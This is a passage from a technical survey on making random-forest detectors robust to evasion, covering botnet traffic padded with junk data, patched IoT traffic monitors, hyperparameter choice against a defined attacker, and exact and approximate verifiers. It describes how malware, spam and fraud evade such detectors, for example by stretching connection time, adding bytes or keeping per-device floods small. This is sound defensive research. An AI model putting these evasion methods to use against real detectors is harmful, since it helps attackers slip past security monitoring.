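Their attacker controls the infected computers but can't query the detector. To avoid detection, the malware keeps connections open longer or adds junk data. The researchers increased one or more of four attributes: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and number of packets. The smallest increase was 1 second, 1 byte or 1 packet, and the largest was 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes or 100 packets. They also updated attributes that depend on these four, such as bytes per second. The 15 combinations of attributes,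 nine sizes of change and six botnets gave 810 altered data sets.

| Detector | Malicious flows detected, unaltered | Malicious flows detected, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary forest, retrained on altered examples | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Forest trained on vote shares | 97.5% | 51.5% |

Training on vote shares doubled the detection of altered flows without lowering the detection of unaltered ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rose slightly on unaltered traffic, from 97.7% to 98.0%. The gain in detection was greatest for large changes. At the two largest sizes, the new detector still found about half of the malicious flows, while the ordinary forest found about 15%.

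The retrained forest did almost as well, but it had an advantage because Apruzzese and colleagues added 10% of the altered flows to its training data and then tested it on the same altered data sets. Training the other forest on vote shares used no altered flows, so its builder doesn't have to guess what attackers will do.

It is less clear that the softer labels caused the gain. The researchers chose each model's settings separately, and the second forest tries half of the attributes at every split, more than the usual square root of their number. Comparing it with a forest that has the same settings but ordinary labels would show how much the softer labels contribute.

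The test also used fixed changes instead of searching for ones that fool the new detector. Other researchers with full knowledge of the model had already evaded distilled neural networks. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic, because anyone with that much access could do worse damage in other ways. A white-box test would still show the worst case, and the exact method from Kantchelian's team would work here because the second forest averages the numbers in its leaves. Until someone runs such a test, 51.5% is an upper limit on the detection rate against an attacker who chooses the best change for each flow.

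The researchers also tried removing the four altered attributes from the ordinary forest. On unaltered traffic, this lowered detection to 89.7% and precision to 85.0%, and they rejected the method because of the false alarms. They did not report how this forest performed on altered traffic. If the changes did not affect this forest, it would detect far more altered flows than the forest trained on vote shares. But the four attributes they list don't include bytes per second or total bytes, which also change when the malware adds junk data, so the attack could probably still affect the forest's answers.

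### Adding upper limits to finished trees

A builder can also repair a forest without retraining it. *AdIoTack* (Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, 2022) repaired the household traffic monitor from Pashamokhtari's thesis this way. Attackers could hide a flood of packets from that monitor because many leaves had no upper limit on the attributes the flood raises. If a path tests only whether a device sent more than 100 packets, a device that sent a million reaches the same leaf as one that sent 101.

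The repair, which the researchers call patching, adds a test just before such a leaf, with the limit set to the highest value in the training data for that device. For example, the Amazon Echo smart speaker never sent more than four DNS packets in a minute, so any "Amazon Echo" leaf that lacks a limit on this attribute gets the test "at most 4 outgoing DNS packets". Traffic above the limit goes to a new leaf that predicts "malicious", so the tree no longer votes for the device. If enough trees do the same, the device's score falls below the alarm limit.

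The researchers distinguish between two kinds of patch:

| Patch | Where it adds a limit |
|---|---|
| Essential | On leaves whose path tests the attribute but sets only a lower limit |
| Additional | On every leaf, for attributes that the builder selects, even if the path never tests them |

Additional patches on all 16 attributes would give the most protection but make the trees larger and slower. The researchers therefore used an additional patch on only one attribute, the number of packets a device sends to the internet.

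They tested the patched forest on attacks of 100 to 1,000 packets that had evaded the original one. Essential patches were enough to detect every SSDP attack and 86% of the largest SYN attacks, which use the packets that open TCP connections. With the additional patch, the results were:

| Attack packets per minute | SSDP attacks detected | SYN attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 100% | 63% |
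| 200 to 700 | 100% | 75% |
| More than 700 | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the patched forest detected 92% of the attacks. The SYN attacks that still got through averaged 117 packets. The largest had 636 and came from a Chromecast, a video-streaming device that probably sends many packets in normal use. When Pashamokhtari and colleagues repeated their search on the patched forest, they found no way to hide attacks much larger than that.

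For an attribute with an additional patch, the protection doesn't depend on the search. If a device sends more packets than it ever did in training, every leaf for that device rejects the traffic, so no tree votes for it, and no combination of harmless-looking packets can restore those votes. Patches also can't make an attack easier to hide in this forest, because they only remove votes for devices, and every device needs more than half of the votes to avoid an alarm. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, as the phishing forest shows.

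After essential patching, accuracy on the test data stayed at 96% and the false alarm rate did not change. (The paper gives this rate as 9% in one place and 0.09% in another.) The researchers report these figures only for the essential patches. Because the limits are taken from the training data, no training record exceeds them, but later traffic can. A software update that makes a device send more data could therefore cause false alarms until the builder raises the limits. The method also suits household devices better than laptops or phones, whose highest normal traffic depends on what their users do.

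Patching works here because the attacker has to push an attribute far above its normal range. An upper limit has no effect on a spammer who lowers an email's share of dollar signs, because that moves the share into the normal range. It also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps each device's flood small. A hundred packets a minute from one light bulb do little harm, but an attacker who controls devices in thousands of homes could combine such small floods into a large attack.

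## How to choose the settings for a given attacker

The best depth, number of trees and attribute rule depend on what the attacker can change, so the builder has to describe the attacker before comparing forests. A workable order is:

1. List the attributes that the attacker can change, in which direction and at what cost.
2. Fix the attack budget.
3. Choose candidate depths, tree counts and rules for the use of attributes.
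4. Train a forest for each combination, with several random seeds.
5. Measure clean and robust accuracy on validation data, which the forests have not seen in training.
6. Choose a setting on both measures.
7. Test the chosen forest once, on held-out data that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Describing the attacker

Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest several questions for the first step. One is how much money a change costs, since registering a new domain is cheaper than renting a server. Another is whether the attack still works after the change. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency can't remove its mining function. A third is whether the change draws attention, as when an account suddenly posts more than 99% of other users do. The answers often differ by direction, so each attribute needs two entries, one for raising it and one for lowering it.

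Their Twitter spam filter has 25 attributes and therefore 50 entries. The cost was negligible for 24 of them and high for only three.

The budget should follow from this list. It can limit the number of changes or their size. If it limits size, ideally each attribute and direction should have its own limit.

The candidates should differ mainly in depth and in how the trees use attributes, because the number of trees has had little effect on robustness in most experiments. Two tree counts may be enough. If the builder uses robust splits, the ε used in training is also a setting to tune, and it can differ from the attack budget.

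### What clean accuracy misses

Many builders would keep the forest with the highest clean accuracy, as researchers often do. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose forests this way for four data sets, and on three of them the most accurate ordinary forest had a maximum depth of 14, the deepest they tried. If greater depth makes a forest easier to evade, choosing by clean accuracy leads to a fragile forest.

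Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured both kinds of accuracy exactly on small random forests for two tasks. In the collision-detection task, the attacker could change each of six attributes by up to 0.05, with most attributes scaled from 0 to 1. In the digit task, the attacker could change the pixels in any one 5 × 5 window by one grey level out of 255.

| Depth, trees | Collisions: clean | Collisions: robust | Collisions: time | Digits: clean | Digits: robust | Digits: time |
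|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s | 93.8% | 75.2% | 254 s |
| 10, 25 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s | 94.2% | 74.8% | 1,217 s |
| 15, 20 | 93.0% | 34.1% | 273 s | 95.8% | 82.8% | 436 s |
| 15, 25 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 1,651 s | 96.0% | 84.0% | 2,141 s |
| 20, 20 | 94.2% | 29.5% | 367 s | 96.0% | 82.3% | 391 s |
| 20, 25 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s | 96.4% | 83.7% | 1,552 s |

On the collision data, the most accurate forest resisted the attack on only 29.6% of the inputs. Giving up 4.5 points of clean accuracy would have raised this to 50.3%. On the digits, the most accurate forest was within 0.3 points of the most robust one, and greater depth mostly helped. A builder can't tell in advance which case applies, so they need to measure both clean accuracy and robustness.

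### A worked choice for a spam filter

All figures in this example are invented. A spammer can change up to two attributes of an email's text and links by any amount, but cannot change the age of the sending domain. The validation set has 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and the legitimate ones are unaltered. Every candidate forest blocks about 1% of legitimate mail.

| Forest | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2 changes | Robust, 4 changes | Robust, 2 changes including domain age |
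|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 300 trees, no depth limit | 98% | 70% | 56% | 69% |
| B: 300 trees, depth 8 | 97% | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| C: 100 trees, depth 8 | 96% | 80% | 64% | 76% |
| D: 300 trees, depth 8, attributes weighted by cost | 95% | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| E: 300 trees, depth 4 | 93% | 83% | 68% | 79% |
| F: 300 trees, 8 leaves, attributes divided among the trees | 92% | 86% | 80% | 85% |

The first step is to drop every forest that another beats on both clean and robust accuracy. Against two changes, B beats C, and D beats E and F. The choice among the remaining forests, A, B and D, depends on how much clean accuracy the builder is willing to give up. A builder who wants a robust accuracy of at least 80% and, subject to that, the highest clean accuracy would choose B.

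A would have been the choice on clean accuracy alone. The gap between A and B is larger for spam alone than in overall accuracy, because correctly delivered legitimate emails contribute 49.5 points to every accuracy figure. A stops 97% of unaltered spam and B stops 95%, but when the attacker makes two changes, A stops only 41% and B stops 63%.

If the attacker's budget doubles to four changes, the same three forests are still not beaten on both measures by any other forest, but B's accuracy under attack falls to 65%. Of the three, only D now meets the requirement, and choosing it lowers clean accuracy by two points.

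Suppose instead that the spammer still makes at most two changes but starts buying old domains. D's weights were set as if domain age couldn't be changed, so D relies heavily on it, and its robust accuracy falls from 88% to 66%. A and B now beat D on both measures. No other forest beats A, B, E or F on both, and of these four only F reaches 80%. The builder should also retrain D with a weight that reflects how easily the spammer can change domain age, and add the new forest to the candidates.

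In the original case, B only narrowly meets the 80% requirement. With 500 spam emails, its robust accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the true figure could easily be below 80%. A larger validation set would reduce this error. If B then scores 79% on the held-out data, the builder should report 79% rather than choose another forest by its held-out score, which would turn that data into a second validation set.

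### Measuring robust accuracy from both sides

An attack can miss successful changes, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier gives the exact value or, if it fails to certify some safe inputs, a lower bound. Bilstra (2021), in *FATE*, draws the same distinction for the minimal evasion distance, and *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses both methods to bound the robust accuracy of neural networks from above and below.

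Suppose a forest misclassifies 5 of 100 emails without an attack. An attack fools it on another 30, and a verifier certifies 50. The remaining 15 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 50% and 65%.

These bounds can settle a comparison without an exact search. Another candidate with the same clean accuracy and a certified robust accuracy of 70% must be better than this forest. The builder can save the slow exact check for the candidates that are still close.

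The gap between the bounds can be large. In their work on verification, Chen and colleagues measured L-infinity distances on ordinary boosted trees with attributes scaled from 0 to 1. They attacked the trees with the boundary-distance method, which uses only the model's outputs.

| Data set | Distance found by the attack | Exact distance | Verifier's lower bound | Exact time per input | Verifier's time per input |
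|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

On web spam, the attack overstated the true distance about 35 times, while the verifier's bound was about a third too low.

### How current verifiers work

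The exact mixed-integer program works on any ordinary forest, but it can be slow. Three other methods show how a verifier can save time.

The verifier by Chen and colleagues merges trees in small groups. In the earlier three-tree example, the spammer may change each count by up to 2. Checking the trees separately can't rule out an evasion, because trees 1 and 2 could each vote "legitimate". The verifier merges these two trees and lists only the pairs of leaves that one email can reach. It finds that at most one of the two trees can vote "legitimate", so it certifies the email. With more trees, it can merge the groups again for a tighter bound, but each round takes longer. The method accepts any box of allowed changes, so the builder can set separate limits for each attribute and freeze the attributes the attacker can't change.

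Veritas, the search from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, picks leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice of leaves, it adds up their values and the highest value still possible in each remaining tree. It always extends the choice with the highest total. In the example, the total starts at 2 and drops to 1 as soon as Veritas picks either leaf of tree 1, which again proves the email safe.

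If time runs out, the highest total is still a valid upper bound on the model's output. Veritas can also give less weight to the trees it hasn't reached yet, so that it completes examples sooner. These examples give a lower bound, and one of them may be an actual evasion. One test allowed only a fixed number of added words, which would suit a spammer with an L0 budget.

Veritas gave a tighter bound than the merging method in all 12,600 calculations on boosted trees for handwritten digits. It reached the merging method's best bound sooner in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times as fast in 59%. The experiments included no random forests.

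VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, lists every reachable combination of leaves. It goes through the trees one by one and narrows the box of possible inputs at each test. If the box becomes empty, VoTE drops that combination. The forest gives the same output for every input in a box that remains after the last tree, and VoTE compares that output with the correct class. The result is exact as long as the verifier and the deployed forest round numbers the same way, so VoTE uses the same 32-bit numbers as scikit-learn.

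### How running time grows

In VoTE's collision-detection experiment, increasing the number of trees from 20 to 25 multiplied the running time by 5 to 7, and increasing the depth from 10 to 20 multiplied it by 7 to 9. In the digits experiment, the extra trees multiplied the running time by 4 to 5, but forests of depth 20 were faster to check than those of depth 15.

If every five additional trees multiplied the time by six, a forest of 100 trees would take about 470 billion times as long as one of 25. The real factor would be smaller, because the number of combinations grew more slowly as trees were added to the collision model, but this method is still unlikely to handle forests of normal size.

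The training data also affect robustness and how long the check takes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained the collision forests with 25 randomly altered copies of every example. For the forest of 25 trees with depth 20, robust accuracy rose by only three points, while the check took almost 15 hours instead of 42 minutes because the noisy data had produced longer branches and therefore more combinations.

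Verifiers that translate trees into logical formulas have similar limits. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) notes that each extra level of depth doubles the number of paths in a tree. One of its checks timed out on models with 190 or more trees.

A builder who needs exact results for a large forest can use a large-spread forest, which can be checked exactly in polynomial time. For an ordinary forest, a practical compromise is to tune with a strong attack and an approximate verifier, then run an exact method on the final candidates for as long as time allows.

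### The cost of each stage

Gerlach and colleagues tested such a procedure for a builder with no particular attacker in mind. They first chose an L-infinity budget for each of six data sets, then tuned and trained eight kinds of model, and recorded how long an exact solver took to check the models.

They again looked for the budget at which an attacker could fool an ordinary forest on 10% of the inputs it classified correctly, reasoning that detectors would probably catch larger changes. The search starts with a guess, counts the successful evasions and adjusts the guess. For example, if a budget of 0.03 fools the forest on 6% of these inputs and 0.05 on 14%, the next guess might be 0.04. The search stores the smallest change found for each input, so later rounds have less to check.

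In the second stage, they tuned each model for clean and robust accuracy together. The table shows the median clean accuracy over seven runs, followed by the median robust accuracy. The GROOT forest uses Vos and Verwer's robust splits, and the forest in the next column uses the earlier robust splits by Chen's team.

| Data set | Budget, with standard deviation | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Earlier robust splits | Provably robust boosting |
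|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 95%, 88% | 94%, 83% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 94%, 88% | 92%, 90% |
| Credit risk | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 74%, 71% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult income | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
| Malware | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 57% | 60%, 60% |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 ± 0.000003 | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 76%, 73% | 78%, 78% |

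Tuning an ordinary forest for both measures worked about as well as robust training on the wine, credit risk and income data, but robust training made a large difference on malware and payment fraud. An ordinary forest is therefore worth including among the candidates, though tuning it may not be enough.

The payment fraud result also shows a weakness of the automatic budget. The budget should have made an ordinary forest lose about 10% of its correct answers, but the tuned forest lost 87%. On the income data, it lost about 1%. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that an ordinary forest can do better than the budget implies because the second stage also tunes it for robustness, but that would not explain the payment fraud result, where the forest did much worse. A more fundamental problem is that this budget describes how fragile a forest is, not what a fraudster can do. It is useful for comparing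 training methods, but knowledge of a real attacker should take precedence.

The ordinary forests trained in less than a second and the two robust forests in about 0.2 to 4 seconds. Provably robust boosting took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes. *Treant* forests took 9 to 48 minutes on the three smallest data sets and ran out of time on the others.

Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set. Ordinary forests and the two fast robust forests took about ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees, and the robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Since the builder has to check every candidate, verification can easily take up most of the tuning time. To reduce that time, Gerlach's team checked robustness during tuning only on the validation set, a small part of the data. The models differed in depth and number of trees,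 so these times don't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Errors that distort the choice

A weak attack can overstate the candidates' robustness and also rank them incorrectly. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, Rajhans and Khawarev's random forest looked more robust than XGBoost under HopSkipJump but less robust under Square Attack. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also warns that fragile auditing methods can make a model look more robust than it is. Attacks that need gradients cannot test a forest, and at least one of the attacks used should search the trees directly.

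Attacks that produce impossible inputs make a forest look weaker than it is, so their result isn't an upper bound on its robustness against the real attacker. A verifier's lower bound remains valid when the verifier allows impossible inputs, because certification also covers the possible ones, but the bound may be needlessly low. Categorical features need particular care because replacing categories with numbers, as Gerlach and colleagues did, arbitrarily makes some categories look closer together than others.

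A useless filter can also have high robust accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models for payment fraud gained robustness by mostly predicting the larger class. Reporting the detection rate and the false alarm rate for every candidate would show this.

Tuning on the test set overstates the robust accuracy of the selected forest. Suppose 30 forests all have a true robust accuracy of 80%, and the builder measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 inputs. The best will score about 82.5% by luck. On a shared test set, the forests' errors overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

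The random seed also affects the result. In the efficiency study, the standard deviation of the malware budget was about 70% of its mean, so a single run could have given a budget several times too large or too small. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) raises the same concern about certified models. Training each candidate with several seeds and comparing the medians makes the choice more reliable. But a builder who relies on a certificate has to deploy the forest that the verifier checked, not a new one grown with the same settings.
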